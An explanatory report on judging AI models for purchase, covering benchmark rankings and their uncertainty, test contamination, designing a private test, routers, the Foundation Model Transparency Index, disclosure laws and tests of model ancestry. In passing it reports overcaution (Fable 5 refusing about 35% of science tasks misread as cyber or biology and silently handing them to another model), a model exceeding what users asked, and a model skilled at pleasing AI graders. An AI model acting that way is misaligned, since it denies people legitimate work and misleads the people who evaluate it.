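Model A leads the ranking, but B is ten points better at calculating deposits. The average weights the three tasks equally, and few customers divide their work that way. If the other two tasks split the remaining requests equally, B is the better choice for the whole app when deposits make up more than 43% of requests.

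Real models also change places from test to test. When Fable 5 came out, it led APEX-SWE, a test of software work by the company Mercor, by 20 points. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that it came second on APEX-Agents, the company's test of models as agents, with 45.0% to Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49.6%. The margins of error were about 4 points either way. If those are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time. Fable 5's lead on APEX-SWE is therefore much more certain than its second place on APEX-Agents. Gemini also used more than three times as many tokens, which would matter to anyone paying by the token.

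ARC Prize's list contains a larger reversal. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of still puzzles, and Grok 4.7 scored 61.4%. On ARC-AGI-3, Grok scored 10.1% and DeepSeek 5.8%. The list doesn't give the setups, so differences between them might explain some of the reversal.

The testing company Vals AI's results page, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), lists the model first on four of some 30 tests and 22nd of 48 on its weakest. On another test it ranked fourth despite scoring 100%, presumably because other models also had perfect scores. A rank can therefore make a difference between models look larger than it is, or suggest a difference where there is none.

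### Two models with the same score and different errors

A single test can hide a difference as well. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2026), lets a model decline to answer. Its index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 got the same index score in different ways. From the published rates, 1,000 questions would give roughly these results:

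| | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 672 | 238 | 434 |
| Fable 5 | 654 | 220 | 434 |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong answers than Fable 5. It is the better model for brainstorming or a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does no harm. But a tenant who withholds rent because of a wrong answer may lose the flat. If the app's maker adds one point for each right answer and subtracts three for each wrong one, Fable 5 scores −6 and Fable 5.1 scores −42.

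One name in a table may also cover two models, as when Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench. The fallback was far more common on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks there. Its classifiers treated science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The testers found the switch in a separate log entry, not in the response.

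They then compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on only the tasks it had completed alone and once including those where Opus 4.8 had helped. The second comparison is relevant to a chemist because it includes the tasks where the switch to Opus 4.8 happens, while an accountant can probably rely on the first.

A score may be missing from a ranking for reasons unrelated to how good the model is. ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention and the foundation didn't want to hand over its hidden questions. It tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because it had little time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

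### Hidden questions and leaked answers

A benchmark measures ability only if the model hasn't seen the answers in training. Public questions end up on websites and in code collections, and developers train on both. Even without the exact answers, a model can become familiar with the format. ARC Prize (2025), in its analysis of the 2025 competition, described a model that used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the test prompt didn't explain it. The model had evidently seen such puzzles before, which gave it help that a person taking the test for the first time would not have had, even if it didn't know the solutions.

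The foundation therefore reports top scores only on hidden tasks, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. It has two hidden sets, one of which is for the competition and can be seen by very few people. The foundation has to send the other, the semi-private set, to the companies' servers whenever it tests their models. It forbids the companies from keeping the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time, which is partly why it replaces its benchmarks about once a year.

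It also compares scores on public and hidden games. According to ARC Prize, the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so a model should do better on the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 7.8% on the hidden games and 13.3% on the public ones. This could mean that the public games had become familiar. But there are only 25 public games, and if they all count equally, completing one more perfectly adds 4 points to the score, so a gap of 5.5 points between single runs is weak evidence.

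Because the questions are secret, a buyer can't inspect them to judge whether they resemble the work in hand. ARC Prize publishes recordings of the runs and sample games, which helps. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and ARC Prize writes that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A perfect score shows that a model can learn a small, strict system by experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will understand a vague request from a colleague.

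GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of that difference. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the model, most of them negative despite its excellent scores. It solved extremely hard problems but struggled with what the user wanted, and often did more than anyone had asked. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". People who post about a new model aren't a random sample of its users, so their reactions don't give a failure rate, but they do reveal a complaint that a puzzle game would not have.

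### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a buyer's situation because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which an agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

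The value of such a rate depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, an AI agent costs $10, and checking the agent's work costs $30. If the agent fails, the client pays the freelancer to do the job from scratch.

| Success rate | Average cost per job with the agent tried first |
|---|---|
| 41.3% | $157 |
| 21% | $198 |

The client saves about a fifth with the best model and almost nothing with the others. The index leaves out the time spent checking results, and a client who needs an hour to check each one would lose money on all three models. The overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of project succeed. A model that handles most of the data work and none of the animation could have the same score as one that does the reverse.

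FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October, tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a change written by an AI. This is a stricter test than whether the program runs, because a maintainer also rejects code that is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. So about half of its changes would still need more work, and the score doesn't show how much each would need, which might range from a new variable name to a new design.

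The price of each result matters too. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2, which include FrontierCode 2.0, plot scores against cost. Mowshowitz noted that in most of them, the top scores of the Claude and OpenAI models were similar, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. However, OpenAI chose the charts. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, Fable 5.2 led at max effort but tied with its rivals at the next effort level down, so its lead doesn't matter to a company that would never pay for max effort.

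### Rankings and routers for particular tasks

Separate rankings for each kind of work can correct a misleading average, and many sites now have them for coding, law or long documents. In the invented table, a ranking for deposit calculations would correctly put B first. But each category contains fewer questions than the whole test, so its order is less certain. With a tenth of the questions, the margin of error is about three times as wide. A category may also not match the task. "Law" could consist entirely of US bar exam questions, which would be little help in choosing a model for a German lease.

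A program can also rank models for a single prompt. It learns from many earlier comparisons which models did well on which prompts, then predicts each model's score on the new prompt and sorts the models by score. This avoids fixed categories, but the program may return something close to the overall ranking for an unusual prompt because it has few similar examples, and it has no earlier comparisons for a newly released model.

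A router uses such predictions to choose for the user. In its simplest form, it sends each request to the model with the highest value of

predicted quality − λ × price

where λ is a number that sets how much quality the owner will give up to save money. The owner of the router picks λ. ChatGPT's users had no say in that choice when its router was deciding between fast and slow models.

To see what a good router would have to achieve, suppose a cheap model costs $1 per batch of questions and is right 70% of the time, while a strong model costs $10 and is right 90% of the time. Both are right on 68% of the questions, only the strong model on 22%, only the cheap one on 2%, and neither on 8%.

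| Method | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model for everything | 70% | $1.00 |
| Strong model for everything | 90% | $10.00 |
| 22% to the strong model, chosen at random | 74.4% | $2.98 |
| 22% to the strong model, chosen perfectly | 92% | $2.98 |

A perfect router would beat the strong model at less than a third of the price, but a router that assigned questions to models at random would save just as much money. Savings alone therefore don't show whether a router chooses well. Early testers of Cursor's router reported savings, but to judge it we would also need to know how many more answers it got right than random assignment would at the same cost.

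A router also makes answers harder to trace, so a company that has to record which model advised a customer may be better off using a single, slightly worse model for every request.

### A private test

None of these methods uses the buyer's own work. A private test does, and it needs less equipment than a public benchmark. Suppose the maker of the tenant's app has narrowed the choice to two models. The test could run like this:

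1. Take a random sample of real questions from the app, with personal details removed. Questions that are rare but dangerous to get wrong, such as those about eviction deadlines, go into a separate group.
2. Write down what counts as a correct answer before running either model.
3. Run both models on the same questions with the system prompt, tools, snapshot and effort level that the app will use. Save the record of which model answered, in case a fallback took over.
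4. Give the answers to someone who knows tenancy law, in random order and without the models' names.
5. Note the cost, the delay and the kind of error, as well as the number of correct answers.

A second AI model could mark the answers far more cheaply, but it may overrate answers written to score well. Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A human should at least mark a sample and check that their marks agree with the AI grader's.

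The number of questions depends on how small a difference the app's maker wants to detect. Suppose model A is really right 80% of the time and model B 85%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal models, and 80% power to detect a real one. If each model answers its own separate sample, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.85 − 0.80)²

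which is about 900. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance affects each model's score. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number.

Comparing two models takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Many questions are easy enough for both or too hard for both, so only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose B alone is right on 7% of the questions and A alone on 2%. About 280 shared questions are then enough. On average, B alone would be right on about 20 of them and A alone on about 6. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

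| True accuracy of the two models | Separate questions, per model | Shared questions | Share on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 1,200 | 6% |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 280 | 9% |
| 70% and 85% | 120 | 65 | 19% |

At three minutes per answer, marking 280 shared questions for two models takes 28 hours, compared with 90 hours for separate samples. Sharing questions saves less time when the models fail on different ones. If their errors were unrelated, the models would disagree on 29% of the questions, and the app's maker would need about 900 shared questions, as many per model as with separate samples.

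A small company may not need such strict proof. The 5% standard makes sense when changing models is expensive, because it guards against switching to a model that is no better. If the app isn't finished yet and both models cost the same, the company only has to pick the better one more often than not. With just 50 shared questions, B would score higher about five times in six and A about one time in fifteen, and they would tie the rest of the time.

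A tie doesn't prove that two models are equal. If both answer the same number of 280 shared questions correctly, either could still be about 3.5 points better. When many models are tested, the winner's score tends to overstate its ability. If five equal models are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the best scorer will on average appear about 2.5 points better than it is. Testing the winner on a second set of questions, used only for that purpose, gives a fairer figure.

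Rare but disastrous errors need separate testing because they barely change an average score. A model that gives no dangerous advice in 280 random questions could still give it about 1% of the time. The eviction questions therefore belong in their own group, where the app's maker can include many more of them than tenants would normally ask.

The test's results also go out of date as new models are released. ARC Prize listed three new OpenAI models in eleven weeks, on 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026. To test a new model, testers can reuse the questions and marking rules, as well as the current model's answers if its snapshot hasn't changed. They then only have to mark the new model's 280 answers, which takes about 14 hours.

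## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and what model documentation leaves out

The maker of the tenant's app needs several days to run a private test, and no buyer can run one on every model for sale. Developers' documents could shorten the list of candidates and give a researcher details to cite, but many of these details are missing. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average was 41 out of 100.

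### What a model card was meant to contain

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It was a short document, published with a model, that gave the model's developer, version, date and preferred citation. It also listed the model's intended uses and users, its unsuitable uses, and the data used to train and test it.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly called for results broken down by group and condition. Suppose a model answers 90% of tenancy questions correctly in English and 60% in Polish. If nine in ten test questions are in English and the rest are in Polish, the overall score is 87%, and a Polish-speaking tenant can't tell from that figure how much worse the answers in Polish will be.

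This format suited a model with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A language model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't test each one for every group of users. The leading laboratories now publish system cards, which are much longer and concentrate on safety tests and safeguards, but still don't break down results by group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most capable models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which test qualities such as fairness.

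### How the Index scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored one leading model from each of 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or none. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

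A company can score zero on an indicator even if it has disclosed some of the required information. To earn the point for basic properties, it must disclose what kinds of input and output the model handles, its size, its components and its architecture. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI's o3 no point because OpenAI had published the inputs and outputs but not the size or architecture.

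| Company and model | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | −5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | New |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | New |
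| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | New |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | New |

Without the top three, the average would be 30. The average for all companies rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41, and the university announced the result as *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). That 17-point fall exaggerates the change, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter and scored a different set of companies. The nine companies in both editions lost only five or six points on average, even under the new indicators. Meta and Mistral became much less open, but IBM and Writer improved.

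The seven companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged 25. Companies that write a report can reveal things no outsider could find, though they may also be more open to begin with. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The paper discloses that the Stanford centres behind the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers publish the companies' reports, so readers can check IBM's high score.

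### Versions, base models and intended use

All 13 companies published a change log, but at least six, including Amazon, DeepSeek and Meta, had no adequate versioning protocol (rules for how they name, update and retire versions). DeepSeek's customers learned from a change log in October 2026 that deepseek-flash had moved to a newer version. With a versioning protocol, they would know in advance when such a move can happen and how much notice they will get. Amazon had described such rules for its Titan models in 2024, including notice of new versions and time to migrate, but told the researchers in 2025 that it didn't publish them for Nova.

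One new indicator covers whether companies disclose the numerical precision of the model customers receive through its main sales channels. Judging by the published subtotals, about half of the companies disclosed this. Seven disclosed which models their own was derived from, or that it wasn't derived from any. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model.

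The Index awards points for clear statements without testing whether they are true. Writer earned the point for disclosing what Palmyra X5 was derived from. In Bruckner's later fingerprint study, Palmyra's one-word answers matched those of the open-weight Qwen3-235B. The point doesn't show whether the two models are related, because a company can earn it either by naming a base model or by stating that there isn't one.

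All 13 companies published which uses they permit, restrict and prohibit, but a permitted use isn't necessarily one the model is good at. For example, anyone may ask a model about German leases, even if it answers badly. The indicator closest to Mitchell and colleagues' intended-use field covers which abilities the developer deliberately improved in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. Seven companies disclosed these abilities. No indicator specifically covers results by group or condition.

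Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None of the twelve reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a buyer can't tell how much a high score depends on questions the model had already seen in training.

### What a buyer finds in a system card

The models in the Index are now old, but later system cards have some of the same gaps. One example is Anthropic's 319-page card for Claude Fable 5. The table compares what Anthropic published at launch and in its developer documentation with what a buyer or researcher would want to know:

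| Question | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| How did the model score on well-known tests? | In the system card |
| Did another model contribute to a score? | In the system card, for Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Can the weights behind the model ID change? | On a separate page about model IDs |
| Does Anthropic deliberately weaken some answers? | On page 13 of the card, but not among the new safeguards in the launch announcement |
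| How often will another model take over in this buyer's work? | Missing, apart from an average for all sessions and figures for particular tests |
| How well does Fable 5 do on ProgramBench? | Missing, because its safeguards block the test |

Buyers therefore often have to search for the information they need. A researcher can easily cite the model ID but has to gather the effort level, fallback setting and test setup from other places.

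A published score can also come from a version of a model that isn't for sale. In its submission to the Index, OpenAI listed a 71% score for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. According to the system card, that score came from a "helpful-only" version. Developers typically train such versions without the usual refusals, to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. This is a sensible way to test for danger, but the 71% is not a score for the model that customers can buy.

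### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, but most of that documentation is not made public. Regulators can request the full file, companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to a shorter one, and the public gets a summary of the training data. The EU's code of practice for these models, which is separate from its code on labelling, provides a standard form with fields for the model's name and versions, any models it derives from, and evidence of authenticity, such as a hash of the weights.

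Wan and colleagues point out that the code only encourages its signatories to consider publishing what they enter in the form. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the penalties a year later, so the Index came too early to measure their effect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report with each new model or substantially modified version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets but must explain why.

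| Information | California: the public | EU: companies building on the model | EU: regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and size | No | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer trained the model | No | Partly | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | No | No | Yes |

If a European company makes the tenant's app, that company is entitled to know the model's size and intended uses. The tenant and an outside researcher can see only what the developer chooses or is required to publish. Neither law entitles the tenant to a record of which snapshot produced a particular answer.

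### Composer 2 and its reported base model

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. It reportedly built the model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This is a normal way to make a specialised model, and the result may be much better at programming than the original. But users can't tell from the product name which model it was built on.

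The base model matters to several kinds of buyer. A company may have rules about models from particular countries, or need to check the original licence. A security team that finds a weakness in Kimi K2.5 would want to test models built on it too. A programmer who uses Kimi K2.5 to review code by Composer 2 may believe the code has had two independent checks, when the models' shared origin could make both miss the same error.

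### How tests of ancestry work

When a developer doesn't name the base model, an outsider can look for inherited habits. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions, because two related models may phrase an answer differently but still pick the same option. The test has three steps:

1. The tester asks the suspected ancestor many questions, repeating each with the options in a different order. The tester keeps questions on which the model firmly prefers the same wrong option every time.
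2. The tester discards questions on which unrelated models often make the same mistake. What remains is a set of unusual errors.
3. The tester puts these questions to the suspected descendant and calculates the share of answers that match the ancestor's.

On 40 such questions chosen for Qwen-2.5-7B, a version of that model with further training matched it on 39. Qwen3-1.7B, an unrelated model, matched it on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. On 40 random questions, the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches for the further-trained version and 21 for Qwen3-1.7B.

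Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The tester needs the suspected ancestor's token probabilities, which are available for an open-weight model like Kimi K2.5 but often not for a closed one. The method also assumes that the seller hasn't altered the descendant to evade the test.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is less reassurance than it appears when the tester has no particular ancestor in mind. Comparing one unrelated model with 50 candidates would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, if the errors were independent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore test all the candidates together. They send the same prompts to every model and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the target's. For each candidate they calculate

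t = (its average distance − the average distance of all candidates) / the variation of that gap between prompts

The candidate with the lowest t is the one that is most unusually close. To check whether chance could explain that value, the researchers use a permutation test, as in Model Equality Testing, but here they shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt. If chance would produce a value that low at most 5% of the time, they add the candidate to a list of likely ancestors, remove it from the pool and test the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate meets that threshold.

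When the 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names, so wrong names were rare. All the models had 3 billion weights or fewer, far fewer than today's leading models. The shuffling also tests only whether one candidate is closer than the others. A model that isn't an ancestor might stand out too if it was trained on similar data or on another model's outputs. For Composer 2, either test could support the reported link to Kimi K2.5, but a line in Cursor's documentation would be clearer and take less work.

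### Why developers withhold information

Anthropic explained its silence on 27 of the 100 indicators with one sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of training data could help someone poison that data. It also argued that computing power figures, combined with a model's size and architecture, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. Finally, it noted that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects.

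Developers also withhold information because of the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a developer that lists its training data may give future claimants evidence to use against it. Publishing a model's risks can also help a customer who later sues over harm.

Wan and colleagues reply that much of the secrecy must be a choice, because companies under similar pressures disclose very different amounts. IBM even disclosed that a Granite model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. This shows that disclosure is possible, but IBM reveals less by describing a small model than OpenAI or Google would by describing their best one. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee full disclosure either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe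 required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the facts a buyer or researcher needs most. A snapshot's name, the precision at which it runs and the rules for replacing it reveal little about how to build a rival. Companies can be open even about some of their security, since Anthropic and Google both described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the index's point for it.

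Business customers may have some leverage over what companies disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average of the seven that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that corporate buyers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks. But the researchers don't expect market pressure to be enough to get companies to disclose details about training data and computing power.

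### A minimum record and a minimum sheet

Most of what a useful record needs already exists in somebody's proposal or product. For a single output, these fields would let another person find out what produced it:

| Field | Who proposes or provides it |
|---|---|
| Model requested, and every model that answered or declined | Anthropic's API supplies most of this, and Bricken and colleagues recommend checking it |
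| Claimed version, date, endpoint address and raw answer | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in their audit of resellers |
| Settings sent with the request, such as temperature | Guan, who would include them in the signed request |
| Precision, and hashes of the weights and system prompt | People in industry and law, according to Sun Media |
| Signature linking the request to the answer | Guan |

An ordinary user could save the date, the displayed model name and the answer today. The hashes and signatures depend on the provider.

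The sheet for a model should fit on a page or two, as Mitchell and colleagues intended. The last column shows how many of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed each item:

| Field | Who proposes it | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version, release date and preferred citation | Mitchell and colleagues | Not scored as such |
| Rules for updating and retiring versions | Wan and colleagues | 7 at most |
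| Change log | Wan and colleagues | 13 |
| Base models | Wan and colleagues, the EU form | 7 |
| Precision in each main sales channel | Wan and colleagues | About half |
| Intended uses | Mitchell and colleagues, SB 53 | Not scored as such |
| Unsuitable uses | Mitchell and colleagues | Not scored as such |
| Results by group and condition | Mitchell and colleagues | Not scored as such |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | Wan and colleagues | 2 |
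| Overlap between training data and tests | Wan and colleagues | 0 |

The Codex and Fable 5 cases suggest that the sheet should list which other models may answer under the same name, which the Index doesn't specifically cover. The sheet should also list the subjects on which the developer limits the model's help, which the Index partly covers by including restricted and prohibited behaviours. Finally, the sheet needs its own date and a list of revisions. Anthropic rewrote the passage on Fable 5's hidden restriction two days after release, so two researchers who cite the same system card may have read different accounts of the model.
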